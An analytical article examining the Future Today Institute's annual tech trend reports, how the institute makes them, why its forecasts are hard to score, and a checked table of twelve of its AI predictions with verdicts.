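# Criticism and track record of the Future Today Institute's trend forecasts

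## What the institute publishes and what it claims

The Future Today Institute is an American consulting firm that advises companies and governments on how new technology may change their business. Amy Webb, a former journalist at the *Wall Street Journal* and *Newsweek* who teaches at New York University's Stern School of Business, founded it in 2006. The firm's best-known product is a free annual report on technology trends, which ran from 2008 to 2025 and had grown to about 1,000 pages by its last edition. Webb presented it each spring at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology and culture festival in Austin, Texas. Searches in English, Portuguese and German found no systematic outside scoring of her forecasts, so any assessment of their reliability has to start with the reports and the institute's account of how it makes them.

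### The firm and its free report

The institute began as Webbmedia Group, a practice for the news industry, and became the Future Today Institute in 2016, after taking on work in other fields, according to its company history. It has been called the Future Today Strategy Group (FTSG) since March 2025. In *Our Next Chapter*, Webb (2025) called it "still the same company", with a renewed commitment to tying its view of the future to its clients' strategy.

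The institute sells advice, talks and workshops. FTSG's services page lists a statement of where a company wants to stand in five to ten years, a roadmap for getting there, and quick reviews of a single large decision. The *2018 Tech Trends Report* (Webb, Levkovitz and Perez, 2018) has an appendix of every organisation it mentions, with asterisks beside those the institute advised. These include Microsoft, Cisco, Citibank, Visa, Salesforce, and the US Departments of Defense and State.

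Those asterisks matter because the trend entries name companies to watch, and some of those companies pay the institute. The institute states that it owns no shares in any of them. In the executive summary of FTSG's *2025 Tech Trends Report* (2025), it again warns that clients appear in the text, but the notice no longer mentions an asterisk, so it doesn't help readers identify the clients.

The institute gives away its research, probably because many clients first encounter it through the report. Its creative director, writing on FTSG's website about its standing with Fortune 500 companies, said "it all started with a report". By 2018 the institute counted more than six million cumulative views. At a journalism conference in 2017, Webb posted a link to her entire body of work, along with a separate set of 75 trends for news organisations, the ONA Student Newsroom (2017) reported. Webb also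 uses the publications to make a sales argument. In her opening letter to the 2018 edition, she warned that failing to track trends would put a reader's "competitive advantage, growth and survivability at risk".

The report therefore has two purposes, and the second, attracting attention, rewards breadth and striking language more than being right three years later. This doesn't make the forecasts wrong. Press coverage can make their accuracy even harder to judge. *The 5 convergences that will redefine business* is paid content in Fortune in which Webb explains her own ideas, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*, an ordinary article in the same magazine, introduced Webb as a futurist who "called the rise of AI" years ago. That description is evidence of her reputation, but evidence of accuracy would require a list of her dated forecasts, including the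 misses.

### How a trend reaches the page

In its 2018 report, the institute defines a trend as "a new manifestation of sustained change" in an industry, in society or in human behaviour. A trend is therefore already under way, and naming one is not by itself a prediction. Webb gave an example on the business podcast Masters of Scale in March 2026. When people were using Foursquare and similar apps to "check in" at cafés and earn badges, she said, most observers thought the badges were the trend, when it was actually location services built into phones and social networks. The example is fair, but it also shows how much depends on the wording, because a trend described that broadly can continue even if every company that first embodied it fails.

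The method for finding trends has six steps, which the institute draws as a funnel.

1. Researchers look for weak signals, meaning early and marginal developments that may grow into a trend. The 2018 edition closes with ten of them for the following year, among them Nissan's work on a car that reads its driver's brain signals. Researchers map such signals and the links between them in what the institute calls a fringe sketch.
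2. They sort the material under six headings to find patterns: contradictions, inflections (a misprint makes them "infections"), practices, hacks, extremes and rarities.
3. They question each pattern to decide whether it is really a trend.
4. They "calculate the ETA", which means estimating how fast the trend is moving and whether the timing suits the organisation.
5. They write scenarios.
6. They test the resulting strategy, asking whether the scenarios cover enough ground and whether their own confidence is justified.

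Step four sounds the most like forecasting, but Webb and her co-authors describe it in one sentence, with no worked calculation. None of the six steps involves checking how last year's trends turned out. Webb later published a ten-step version in *Harvard Business Review*. According to Business Data Solutions' *Future Today Strategy Group* (2026), a set of reading notes, it ends with "measure & recalibrate". That step comes straight after the client carries out its strategy, which suggests that it measures the strategy rather than the forecast behind it.

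This practice, called strategic foresight, uses signals, trends and scenarios to prepare an organisation for several possible futures. A scenario is a short story about one way the future could go. A company might write one in which its main supplier disappears and ask whether its five-year plan would survive. The exercise can be worth doing even if the supplier is still there in five years, so a scenario that doesn't come true is not necessarily a bad one.

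In measured forecasting, by contrast, the forecaster names an event, a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that a certain law passes by the end of the year. Someone later checks what happened and scores the forecast. A single forecast proves little, but a few hundred will show whether events the forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

People use the word "forecast" for both, and the institute has not always distinguished between them. Its older website described the Future Today Institute as a leader in "futures forecasting" and offered to forecast "the future of [x]" for large companies and agencies. In 2025, however, Webb wrote that the report "isn't designed to predict the future". A newcomer who read the first description could easily expect forecasts that can be scored.

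### Six items and a chart

For each trend, the 2018 report is meant to supply six pieces of information: a key insight, some real-world examples, a note on what comes next, a watchlist of organisations, the number of years the trend has been on the institute's list, and a graphic called the Action Meter. The edition has more than 225 trends (the institute's *2019 Tech Trends Report* has 315), and not all of them include all six. The entry on "Proprietary, Homegrown AI Languages", for example, is a single paragraph. In it, the institute observes that large companies are releasing their own programming languages for AI, mentions one from Uber, and concludes that this signals "likely fragmentation". It gives no date and indicates its confidence only with the word "likely".

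The Action Meter is a square with two axes. One runs from low to high certainty, the other from immediate to longer-term impact, and the four fields carry advice: act now, let the trend inform strategy, keep vigilant watch, or revisit later. The chart gives no probabilities, so "high certainty" might mean 60% to one reader and 95% to another, and both could claim afterwards that the outcome agreed with the chart. It is also unclear whether the certainty is that the technology will work, that people will buy it, or only that the trend exists. No year on the time axis marks where "immediate" becomes "longer-term".

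The chart makes more sense as a planning aid. A management team facing 225 trends needs some way to decide which to discuss, and rough sorting may be enough for that. A second grid in the same edition is more openly a planning aid. It sorts technologies by whether they can be made to work and whether the market wants them, and pairs each stage with a modest action, such as appointing one employee to follow the subject or holding a workshop. Webb and her co-authors call "wait and see" a mistake and recommend acting at once, even in a small way. Such advice takes little effort to follow and does not depend much on the forecast being right.

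By 2025 the timing had become more exact. The executive summary of the 2025 report contains a table of 13 fields of technology against 19 industries. The institute assigns each pairing a time band, from "now" to "7-10 yrs", or marks it as of low relevance. A reader can tell when a band has expired, but the table has no certainty axis, and the institute does not say what counts as an impact on an industry such as hospitality.

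### What makes the futurist "quantitative"

In the 2018 edition, Webb introduces herself as a "quantitative futurist". The phrase still appears on her World Economic Forum biography page, next to the claim that her team advises a significant portion of the Fortune 100. It seems to mean that her work starts from data rather than intuition. According to the 2025 report, the institute draws on patent and trademark filings, scientific papers, investment flows, economic indicators, regulation, media coverage and online activity. A "proprietary system" detects signals in this material, and the institute groups them into themes, evaluates them against "standardized criteria" and assesses each resulting trend for trajectory, momentum and timing.

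The institute describes a quantitative process but includes hardly any of the quantities. The methodology page gives neither the criteria nor their weights. Webb set out the approach in her 2016 book *The Signals Are Talking*, and six-step and ten-step outlines of it are public. In its website's terms of use, FTSG claims its foresight methods and research frameworks as exclusive intellectual property. An outsider can follow the steps but could not rerun the analysis on the same data to check that it produces the same trends.

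The label "quantitative" also describes the work's inputs better than its outputs. Most of the large-type figures in the 2025 executive summary come from other organisations, such as Stanford, Siemens and the International Monetary Fund, and the editing is not always careful. One page has the entire space economy reaching $1.8 billion by 2035, while the next puts investment by companies and space agencies in the region between the Earth and the Moon at more than $100 billion. The first figure is presumably a slip for $1.8 trillion. The error is weak evidence about Webb's judgement of where technology is going, but it is a reason not to treat "quantitative" as a guarantee of accuracy.

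### The funeral and the Convergence Outlook

The SXSW programme for 14 March 2026 announced the launch of the next trend report, according to a copy of the listing, SXSW for Agents' *Amy Webb Launches 2026 Emerging Tech Trend Report*. Webb instead staged a funeral for the report. Turtschan (2026), who had come expecting the usual report, writes in *Connection in the Age of Emotional Outsourcing* that Webb opened with a eulogy. Harris (2026), who was also in the audience, writes in *SXSW 2026 day four* that the University of Texas marching band took the stage midway through to unveil the report's successor.

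Webb explained the decision to Masters of Scale soon afterwards. She said the world now changes so fast that "as soon as a static report is published ...". She added that the institute had known in 2025 that the 1,000-page edition would be the last.

The replacement is the *Convergence Outlook*, which the institute emails to anyone who fills in a form with their details. Business Data Solutions' *FTSG — Convergence Outlook 2026* (2026) puts it at about 317 pages in five sections. It is shorter than its predecessor and adds decision frameworks and lists of actions to pause or accelerate. It also appears to be a static report, so if the speed of change was reason enough to drop the old format, the same objection seems to apply to the new one.

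Webb's other argument concerns the content. FTSG's *Convergence Outlook* page defines a convergence as several trends, forces and uncertainties interacting so that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and often different in kind. Her example on the podcast was the "post-search internet", in which people put their questions to AI systems instead of a search engine. When the host asked what makes that a convergence rather than a trend, Webb replied that the result is something new. This does not distinguish the two very well, since the institute's definition of a trend also begins with something new.

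The institute also claims that the world has entered a "convergence cycle", a period when many convergences happen at once. It lists seven conditions that make one possible, including a sharp fall in the cost of building and testing things, porous boundaries between industries, and an existing order that is losing legitimacy, but sets no threshold for any of them. Its examples of earlier cycles are the Industrial Revolution, the American-led order after 1945 and the internet boom of the late 1990s, all much easier to recognise with hindsight.

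The idea of convergence predates the funeral. In the 2018 report, Webb and her co-authors wrote that "a critical mass of emerging technologies will converge" that year, and they told organisations to look for connections between trends instead of following them one at a time. They also described a convergence, without calling it one, when they explained why Walmart, as a large grocer, should care about gene editing. They argued that extreme weather would hurt harvests, that edited crops might withstand drought, and that the company could become either a main source of affordable food or the victim of an agricultural start-up.

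"I've said for years and years, the trends alone aren't enough," Webb told Masters of Scale, and the 2018 text supports this. But if trends were already not enough in 2018, that cannot explain why the list had to end in 2026. She says the list ended because the collisions have intensified over the past few years. This may well be true, but she offered no measure of it. The institute says on FTSG's blog that it still tracks trends rigorously, but it has stopped publishing them as an annual list.

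## Turning a trend report into claims that can be checked

To find out how often the institute is right, someone has to turn several hundred trends into statements that could prove true or false. This is hard because of the number of trends and the wording of most of them.

### How many trends there are

The list more than doubled, from 225 trends in 2018 to 574 in 2022, when the report ran to 668 pages, according to Silicon Hills News' *Futurist Amy Webb at SXSW*. Counts for some other years vary by source. For 2020, Diana's *Technology Trends* gives 406, while the blurb on the bookseller Buscalibre's website gives 400. For 2021, Webb announced "500+" trends in a tweet quoted in NISO's *2021 Tech Trends Report Released From Future Today Institute* (2021), and "nearly 500" in a statement quoted in Diana's *What Does A Recent Trend Study Tells Us About The Future?* The advertising trade body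 4A's gives 502 in *2021 Tech Trends Report* (2021).

The figures for 2023 are further apart. Serviceplan (2023), an advertising agency whose staff attended the launch, reported 666 trends, while Creativity Squared's *Amy Webb’s 2023 Emerging Tech Trend Report Keynote at SXSW 2023* (2023) gives 325. The Future Today Institute says on its launch page, *Live at SXSW* (2023), that it tracks "more than 700". It may track some trends without publishing them, which would explain the difference between 666 and 700. The 325 figure is probably wrong, because otherwise the list would have shrunk by almost half in one year and then doubled in the next. The institute's *2024 Tech Trends Report* (2024) puts the count at "nearly 700". For 2025, FTSG advertised the length of the report rather than the number of trends.

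| Edition | Trends | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 225 | about 250 pages |
| 2019 | 315 | about 380 pages |
| 2020 | 406 | – |
| 2021 | 502 | 12 volumes, 504 pages |
| 2022 | 574 | 14 volumes, 668 pages |
| 2023 | 666 | – |
| 2024 | nearly 700 | 16 volumes |
| 2025 | – | 15 volumes, about 1,000 pages |

These totals count headings rather than forecasts. In 2018, smart bras, helmets, gloves and shoes each had a heading. A year later, belts and shoes shared one, while the cannabis trade, absent from the 2018 contents, had five, including delivery logistics and banking help for dispensaries. The Future Today Institute said the number of trends rose to 315 because many technologies were advancing at once. It put the increase at 30%, but the correct figure is 40%. Some of the growth may come from dividing subjects more finely.

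### What a list of successes is worth

A list of trends Webb got right is weak evidence of her accuracy unless it comes with the total number she forecast. If each of the 574 trends in the 2022 edition had only a 10% chance of looking right a few years later, about 57 would. Serviceplan estimates that Webb covered roughly 35 trends in her 2023 talk, so 57 successes would more than fill a talk of that length, and the audience couldn't tell that nine in ten trends had failed. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.

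A single development can also make several entries look right. The 2018 edition has separate entries for natural language understanding, machine reading comprehension and natural language generation, and all three seem correct now that chatbots can read and write well.

Webb defended the report's broad scope in her 2018 letter, calling it "intentional" and comparing a narrower view to looking at the world through a pinhole. A scanning tool is meant to miss little, even if that means more false alarms. A company loses an hour by discussing a technology that goes nowhere, but far more if it never hears of the one that ends its main business. The institute also tells readers not to read the report in one sitting, but to start with the executive summary and then review the trends listed for their own industry.

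Those industry lists narrow the trends down less than one might hope. In the *2018 Tech Trends Report*, the "Pay Special Attention" list for banking has 75 entries, a third of the full count, and the list for corporate boards has 45. Real estate gets only eight, all about data security and privacy, such as ransomware and leaks, with nothing on smart homes or extreme weather. The same eight appear on the list for trade associations and lobbyists, with artificial intelligence added, so they look more like a default than a selection made for each industry. The institute also tells readers not to discount a trend because it seems unconnected to their field, which partly undoes the narrowing.

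The defence still works for a reader who can discard trends with little effort and who judges the report by what it left out. That reader would first list the developments that most changed an industry since 2018, then look for them in the 2018 edition. The defence stops working when somebody offers the successes as proof of foresight, as Fortune did when it introduced Webb as the futurist who called the rise of AI, because the false alarms then have to count too.

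### What a checkable claim needs

A checkable claim specifies an observable outcome, a date, and how an outsider would tell whether the outcome occurred. The outcome must also be unknown when the forecaster makes the claim.

The 2018 edition has a calendar of the year ahead that meets most of these conditions. It lists NASA's InSight lander reaching Mars in November and SpaceX flying two private citizens around the moon in December. InSight landed, but the SpaceX flight did not happen. NASA and SpaceX had announced those plans themselves, so the results are better evidence of how reliable their schedules were than of the institute's judgement.

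Some of the institute's statements about technology come close to being checkable forecasts. NISO's list of highlights from the 2021 report includes the statement that AI would "likely" surpass SuperGLUE, a test of language ability, by the end of that year. This statement has a named test and a deadline, but Microsoft had announced in January 2021, two months before the report appeared, that one of its models had beaten the human score. Another highlight, that "several countries" would launch national AI strategies in 2021 and 2022, has a date but was very unlikely to be wrong.

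A single word can also make a claim impossible to disprove. In the 2025 executive summary, FTSG cites an estimate from a computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI agents "could automate" 80% of coding tasks by 2030. If agents automate only 30% by then, the estimate could still be correct, because "could" means only that 80% was possible. The Action Meter has a similar weakness because it marks certainty only as high or low.

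In her opening letter to the 2018 edition, Webb wrote that in 2018 China would "lay the groundwork to become the world's unchallenged AI hegemon". The institute was more cautious elsewhere in the report, noting that China had failed to deliver on similar promises before and that its investments "could signal" big shifts in geopolitical power. The 2019 edition uses almost the same sentence, with "means" in place of "could signal". The institute had evidently become more confident, but a reader can't tell whether its confidence had risen from 40% to 60% or from 80% to 95%.

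The statement about China could become at least three checkable claims:

1. By the end of 2018, China's government will have a published plan for AI with state money behind it.
2. In December 2026, the most capable AI model open to the public will come from a Chinese company.
3. In December 2026, the most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, will come from a Chinese company.

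The first claim is true, but the *2018 Tech Trends Report* describes the plan and its funding, so it was already true when Webb wrote. The second claim is false. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The third claim is true. The institute also mentioned China's own target of a $150 billion AI industry by 2030. That target is not yet due, and checking it would require an agreed definition of the industry.

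A defender of Webb could therefore report a success, and a critic could report a failure, using tests that both look fair. The third claim is somewhat suspect, because hardly anyone in 2018 would have thought of measuring leadership in AI that way, and a favourable measure is easy to find once the results are in. It is safer to write the tests before checking the results. Webb's sentence was striking because of the word "unchallenged", which so far doesn't describe China's position. Even so, a strict grader could not record a miss, because she gave a date for the groundwork but none for the hegemony.

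### Percentages on stories

Webb gave probabilities at SXSW in 2022, but she attached them to scenarios. DataEthics' *Tech Futurist at SXSW Predicts Gloomy Future* (2022) recorded the figures. For AI in five years, she gave a 20% chance to a good scenario, in which people are fully open about how AI is used, and 80% to a catastrophic one. In the catastrophic one, fake news is everywhere, people cannot tell machine-made material from human work, third parties hold everyone's data, anonymity is impossible, and people wear something to hide their heartbeat from recognition systems. For the metaverse and a decentralised internet in 2032, she gave the good scenario 30% and the bad one 70%. For synthetic biology in 2037, she gave each 50%.

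A story cannot be more probable than its least probable detail. If the catastrophic scenario has an 80% chance, there is at least an 80% chance that by 2027 people will be shielding their heartbeats from AI. Webb probably didn't mean that. If the five details were independent, each would need to be about 96% likely for the whole story to reach 80%. They aren't independent, since a world full of fake news is probably also one where people struggle to recognise it, but each extra detail still lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged.

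Scoring the scenario would be even harder. Suppose that by March 2027 four of the five details have come true, but the fifth hasn't because nobody is hiding a heartbeat. Nothing in the scenario determines whether it then counts as having happened. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A grader who decides that the scenario happened would give Webb 0.04, while one who decides that it didn't would give her 0.64.

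The two probabilities also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed future. The institute had such a category in 2019, when it sorted its 48 scenarios into 17 optimistic, 20 pragmatic and 11 catastrophic. The scenario method doesn't need percentages. In the 2019 edition, the institute traced it to Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation futurist who in the 1950s wrote stories about what could happen in a nuclear war if leaders took certain actions.

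Webb's figures may be best understood as expressing how worried she is. In 2022 she went on to argue that disclosure of AI-generated material should be mandatory, and in 2023 she again gave 80% to a catastrophic scenario, this time for 2033, Serviceplan reported. She could make such a forecast scorable by splitting it into separate claims, each with its own probability. For example, one claim could be that US federal law will require labels on AI-generated video by March 2027, and another could predict the result of a named opinion survey.

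### A trend report that keeps score

Other annual technology reports make predictions that can be checked. Each edition of the State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each prediction specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the next edition grades it and gives a one-line reason. The report has made 78 predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. The other nine predictions are for 2027.

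Whether 48% is good depends on how hard the predictions were. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing within a year. That seems reasonable, but they give no probabilities, so a reader can't check whether their confidence matched the results.

They also grade themselves. In the latest round they recorded two hits, three misses and five partial hits, which gives a success rate of 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. Over the whole record, the equivalent rates are 48% and 67%. They advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, and they say they never edit a prediction after publication, so outsiders can dispute a verdict. However, people with an interest in the result still make the first judgement. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional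 body that has published technology predictions since 2015, also grades itself each year.

Their misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to export controls. In a report without deadlines, the same prediction would now look like a success. It is therefore unfair to compare the 48% with an impression that Webb is usually right, because her trends have no deadlines.

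In an analysis of its predictions up to 2024, the State of AI Report did worst on geopolitics and investment, scoring 38% on each with half credit for partly correct predictions. Each figure rests on only four predictions, so the evidence is thin, but it gives some reason for caution about sweeping statements on China. The State of AI Report also suggests that a long report can still include predictions that can be scored. The Future Today Institute could have kept all 574 trends and added a page with ten predictions.

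### Predictions as commands

Scoring assumes that the forecaster is guessing at an outcome the forecast won't affect. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, questions this in The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast episode from October 2026. She calls a prediction "a command disguised as description". She argues that facts are only about the past and present, so a statement about the future is at best an educated guess, and people usually make one because they want something. For example, a person who says it is going to rain may be proposing to stay in. When a technology executive says AI will do people's jobs next year, employers who believe this buy the product and reorganise around the product, which helps make the prediction true.

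The institute's language fits the first part of this argument, though with little disguise. In both 2018 and 2019, Webb told organisations that "you must factor the trends in this report into your strategic thinking". FTSG sells help with preparing for "living intelligence", its name for the combination of AI, sensors and biotechnology, and warned in 2025 that those who fail to prepare risk being "blindsided by competitors".

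The Future Today Institute has less power to make its forecasts come true than an executive who predicts that AI will replace workers, because the executive may control both the product and a large budget for promoting it, while a consultancy has to work through its clients. Some of the institute's clients are powerful, and a trend could gain money and attention because enough of them read about it in the same report, but there is no evidence of how often this happens. Many of Webb's forecasts are also warnings, which can look like bad forecasts if people act on them. For example, if lawmakers had responded to her 2022 talk with strict disclosure rules, her catastrophic scenario would have become less likely.

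Véliz recommends relying on preparation instead of prediction. This is close to Webb's 2019 advice, "Focus on connections, not predictions", so the two disagree less than the word "command" suggests. A grader can ignore the institute's influence on the outcome for a claim such as China's lead in AI, because one consultancy can have had almost no effect on it. That influence matters more for claims about what large companies will do next, because some of those companies may have been following the institute's advice.

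## Checking the institute's AI predictions

The twelve claims in the table below concern AI or products that depend on it. Each has a date or describes an outcome that an outsider could recognise. Each was also prominent, appearing in one of the institute's executive summaries or trend entries, or in a journalist's account of one of Webb's SXSW talks. Most come from the *2018 Tech Trends Report*, which is old enough to check. The others come from the 2019 and 2025 editions, from an article about the 2018 talk in VentureBeat (2018), a technology news site, and from Silicon Hills News's thirty-point summary of the 2024 talk, which is mostly in the publication's own words.

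Of the twelve claims checked, three were right, four partly right and three wrong. One is not yet due and one is impossible to score. These totals are not a reliable hit rate, because the sample is small and the claims were chosen in 2026, when most of the outcomes were known. The 2018 edition has 27 numbered AI trends, and VentureBeat counted roughly 70 that related to AI in some way, so another dozen might give quite different totals.

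| Claim | Source | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice will account for 50% of North Americans' "interactions" with machines by 2023 | 2018 report | People still mostly type and tap | Wrong |
| 2018 is "the beginning of the end of traditional smartphones", with a transition starting over the next decade | 2018 report | Sales are somewhat lower, but nothing has replaced the phone | Not yet due |
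| The "first personal robots" will reach the market in 2018 | VentureBeat | No general household robot went on sale that year | Wrong |
| Computers "will soon start" to write software themselves | 2018 report | AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies | Right |
| Computers will "spoof our voices" and produce fake video | 2018 report | Both are now cheap and common | Right |
| Machines will read documents and give "a precise answer" instead of a list of links | 2018 report | Search engines and chatbots do this routinely | Right |
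| Malicious actors will "very soon" build autonomous hacking systems | 2018 report | A well-documented case came in 2025 | Partly right |
| Self-driving cars will reach showrooms in 2018, and driverless taxis will begin testing within five years | 2018 report | The taxis came, but the showroom cars did not | Partly right |
| Companies' own AI languages signal "likely fragmentation" | 2018 report | Most of the field settled on the same tools | Wrong |
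| Nine companies are "overwhelmingly responsible" for AI's future | Future Today Institute, 2019 | Two of the three leading developers are not on the list | Partly right |
| "Large action models" will learn from sensors what people do | Silicon Hills News, 2024 | AI that acts arrived, mostly without the sensors | Partly right |
| AI agents "could automate" 80% of coding tasks by 2030 | 2025 report | "Could" allows any result | Impossible to score |

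### Four versions of the voice forecast

VentureBeat and the technology journalist Lorek (2018) covered the same talk but reported different forecasts about voice. Neither matches the printed forecast, which the institute changed a year later.

| Source | What would reach half | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 report | North Americans' interactions with machines | 2023 |
| VentureBeat | All computing (more than half) | 2021 |
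| Lorek | People in developed nations who use voice with machines | 2021 |
| Future Today Institute, 2019 | "The interactions you have with computers" (about half) | End of 2020 |

Lorek's version counts people, so someone who asks a phone for the weather once a week counts as much as someone who dictates all day. That version was already close to true in 2017, when a Pew Research Center survey found that 46% of American adults used voice assistants. On this reading Webb was probably right, but she had predicted very little change.

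The two printed versions count interactions, which is a far more demanding measure. Someone who types or taps through 80 phone sessions a day would need another 80 spoken ones to reach half. Nobody seems to have measured the share directly, but people still mostly type, tap and click, so both versions were wrong on any ordinary meaning of "interaction". VentureBeat's version is wrong for the same reason.

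The institute gave no source for the figure in either edition and did not explain why the deadline had moved forward by about three years. The figure may come from a 2014 forecast by Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, that at least half of all searches would use speech or images within five years.

In 2019 the Future Today Institute told publishers and other companies that they would soon be optimising for voice search, and that "first movers are likely to reap huge windfalls". Google closed its platform for outside developers' voice apps in 2023, and a reader who had acted on the forecast could have lost money. Chatbots did disrupt the search business, as the institute had warned would happen, but people mostly type to them. The institute's broader statement in 2018, that "we are entering an era of conversational interfaces", holds up well if typing counts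 as conversation.

### Phones, wearables and robots

Lorek opened her article by announcing the end of an era for smartphones. The institute was more cautious. After the line about the beginning of the end, it wrote that "during the next decade, we will start to transition" to devices that people wear and control by voice, gesture and touch. To be correct, that forecast needs the transition only to have started by 2028. In December 2019 Webb moved the starting point from a single year to a decade when she told CNN Business that the 2020s would be the beginning of the end, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb shares her predictions for the future of smartphones* (2019).

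The research firm IDC estimates that manufacturers shipped about 1.4 billion smartphones in 2018 and a little over 1.2 billion in 2024. According to Lorek, Webb said in 2018 that people were upgrading less often because each new model was only slightly better than the last. This fits the later decline better than the idea that wearables are taking over, since smart glasses sell in the millions and phones sell more than a billion. The institute also pointed out in the *2018 Tech Trends Report* that nearly all wearables needed a smartphone or computer to work properly, which is a good reason to doubt that they would soon replace phones.

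The same edition gave an unusually exact estimate that companies would sell 345 million wearable devices by the end of 2018. IDC counted about 172 million for that year. The institute may have used a wider definition, but it did not give one. It also told readers to watch Magic Leap, a start-up making augmented-reality glasses, and said augmented reality had the greatest near-term market potential of the technologies in its group. Magic Leap launched its headset in 2018, sold few, and turned from consumers to business customers in 2020.

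The robot claim also differs between sources. In print, the institute said that the first personal robots and butlers "capable of doing multiple tasks" were coming "soon", while VentureBeat reported the year as 2018. In the same entry, the institute wrote that Honda and Sony had already launched robots that offered companionship and some help with housework, so the claim is a forecast only if "multiple tasks" means something more useful than that. The institute also cited a laundry-folding machine backed by Panasonic and the homebuilder Daiwa House, but the start-up developing it went bankrupt in 2019. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for a general household robot in October 2025, about seven years after the date VentureBeat reported.

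### Software, fake video and direct answers

The statement about software is probably the most impressive of the twelve. The institute made it twice in its AI chapter, once in a primer for executives and once in an entry on faster deep learning. GitHub released a preview of Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, in 2021, and AI agents now carry out whole programming projects. The idea was not new in 2018. The year before, researchers at Microsoft and Cambridge had shown DeepCoder, a system that assembled short programs from existing pieces of code. But few businesses were planning for it, so a reader who took the statement seriously would have gained some time. The institute gave the idea no entry of its own, however, and a reader could easily have missed it among 225 trends.

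The institute raised the prospect of audio fraud once computers could imitate people's voices. It also described a 2017 University of Washington project that produced a convincing video of Barack Obama giving a speech he never gave, and told readers to look out for fake news videos in 2018. By 2019, criminals were using cloned voices to steal from companies. The institute's warning was useful for a general business audience, but people who followed the field had already seen the Obama video, and the word "deepfake" had been in use since late 2017.

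The third success was "Machine Reading Comprehension". Under that heading, the institute imagined a search engine that gives an answer and shows where on the page it came from, and an airline mechanic whose computer reads all the technical manuals and suggests likely repairs. Both are good descriptions of what people now do with AI. The institute also suggested that such a system might move to new subjects where nobody had labelled the data, which is close to how today's models work. This trend, too, was already visible, since in January 2018 Microsoft and Alibaba each announced a system that had matched or beaten the human score on a standard reading test.

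None of these claims set a deadline. Copilot arrived three years after the institute said "soon", but the word would presumably have fit a ten-year wait too. When the institute did give a year, as it did for voice, it was too optimistic.

### Cars, hacking and programming languages

Self-driving cars are a partial exception. The institute wrote scenarios for them covering periods from "this year" to 30 years ahead. It said that in 2018 Congress "will fail to pass federal legislation" allowing cars without steering wheels and pedals. Congress did fail, which was not certain in advance because the House had passed a bill in September 2017. For the next one to five years, the institute expected humans to keep driving in many places while driverless taxi services began testing. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. The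 taxi forecast was easier to make because Waymo had begun testing cars with nobody at the wheel before the report came out.

In its summary of the subject a few pages earlier, the institute had predicted that prototypes would move "from car shows to showroom floors" in 2018. No dealer sold a self-driving car that year. The institute also repeated plans by BMW, Audi, Ford and General Motors to begin selling autonomous vehicles within three years, and none of them did. The scenarios were more accurate, perhaps because writing them meant considering what would still be missing at each stage. Elsewhere in the chapter, the institute listed some obstacles, including licensing, the supply of components and public reactions to accidents.

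In 2018 the institute predicted that autonomous hacking systems would "very soon" be able to learn a new environment, find its weaknesses and exploit them. It cited a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines found and repaired software flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. This was later than the forecast implied, but a security team that began preparing in 2018 would have had no reason to regret it.

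The forecast that AI programming languages would fragment was wrong. The institute's example, Uber's language Pyro, runs on PyTorch, a free toolkit from Facebook that most AI researchers later adopted. In the next entry, on AI chips, the institute expected "an eventual convergence" on a few companies with their own chips and languages. The two statements can both be true if fragmentation comes first, but a reader could later quote whichever one turned out better. The chip forecast was fairly good. The institute named Nvidia as one of seven companies working on new designs, though it did not suggest that Nvidia would dominate.

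### What the institute missed

VentureBeat quoted Webb in 2018 on "the big nine companies that control the future of AI": Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, IBM and Facebook in the United States, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China. She thought the three Chinese companies were probably the most important to watch. The Future Today Institute made the list a key takeaway in 2019. The list includes Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic, the other two companies with the strongest public models today. Anthropic was not founded until 2021, but OpenAI had been operating since 2015, and the 2018 edition of the institute's trend report mentions an OpenAI toolkit in an entry on malware.

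The list was still partly right. The institute had said that the nine would fund start-ups and supply researchers with tools and money, and Microsoft did put billions of dollars into OpenAI, while Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. The institute also said that Western businesses would probably have to choose Google, Amazon or Microsoft as their cloud provider, but those were already the three largest. The list was a poor guide to which companies would build the best models.

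The larger omission was the language model that can write about almost anything. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, in 2017, but it is not among the institute's 27 AI trends of 2018. Under "Natural Language Generation", the institute described software that turns structured data, such as company earnings, into short news stories, and predicted that lawyers, doctors and politicians would soon use it. They now use AI to write, but the technology came from a different line of research. The 2019 contents list repeats the heading but doesn't mention transformers or large language models, although Google had released BERT, an influential model of this kind, in October 2018.

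The claim that the institute flagged generative AI early has appeared in the press, and it is fair for sound, images and video. Besides the entry on fake speech, the 2018 edition has one on AI in the creative process, with examples from music and painting. In 2019 the institute added synthetic voices and generative adversarial networks, a method in which two AI systems compete until one produces convincing fakes. *MIT Technology Review* had put that method on its list of ten breakthrough technologies a year earlier. Neither edition gives the claim much support for text, the form in which generative AI first reached a mass public, with ChatGPT in 2022.

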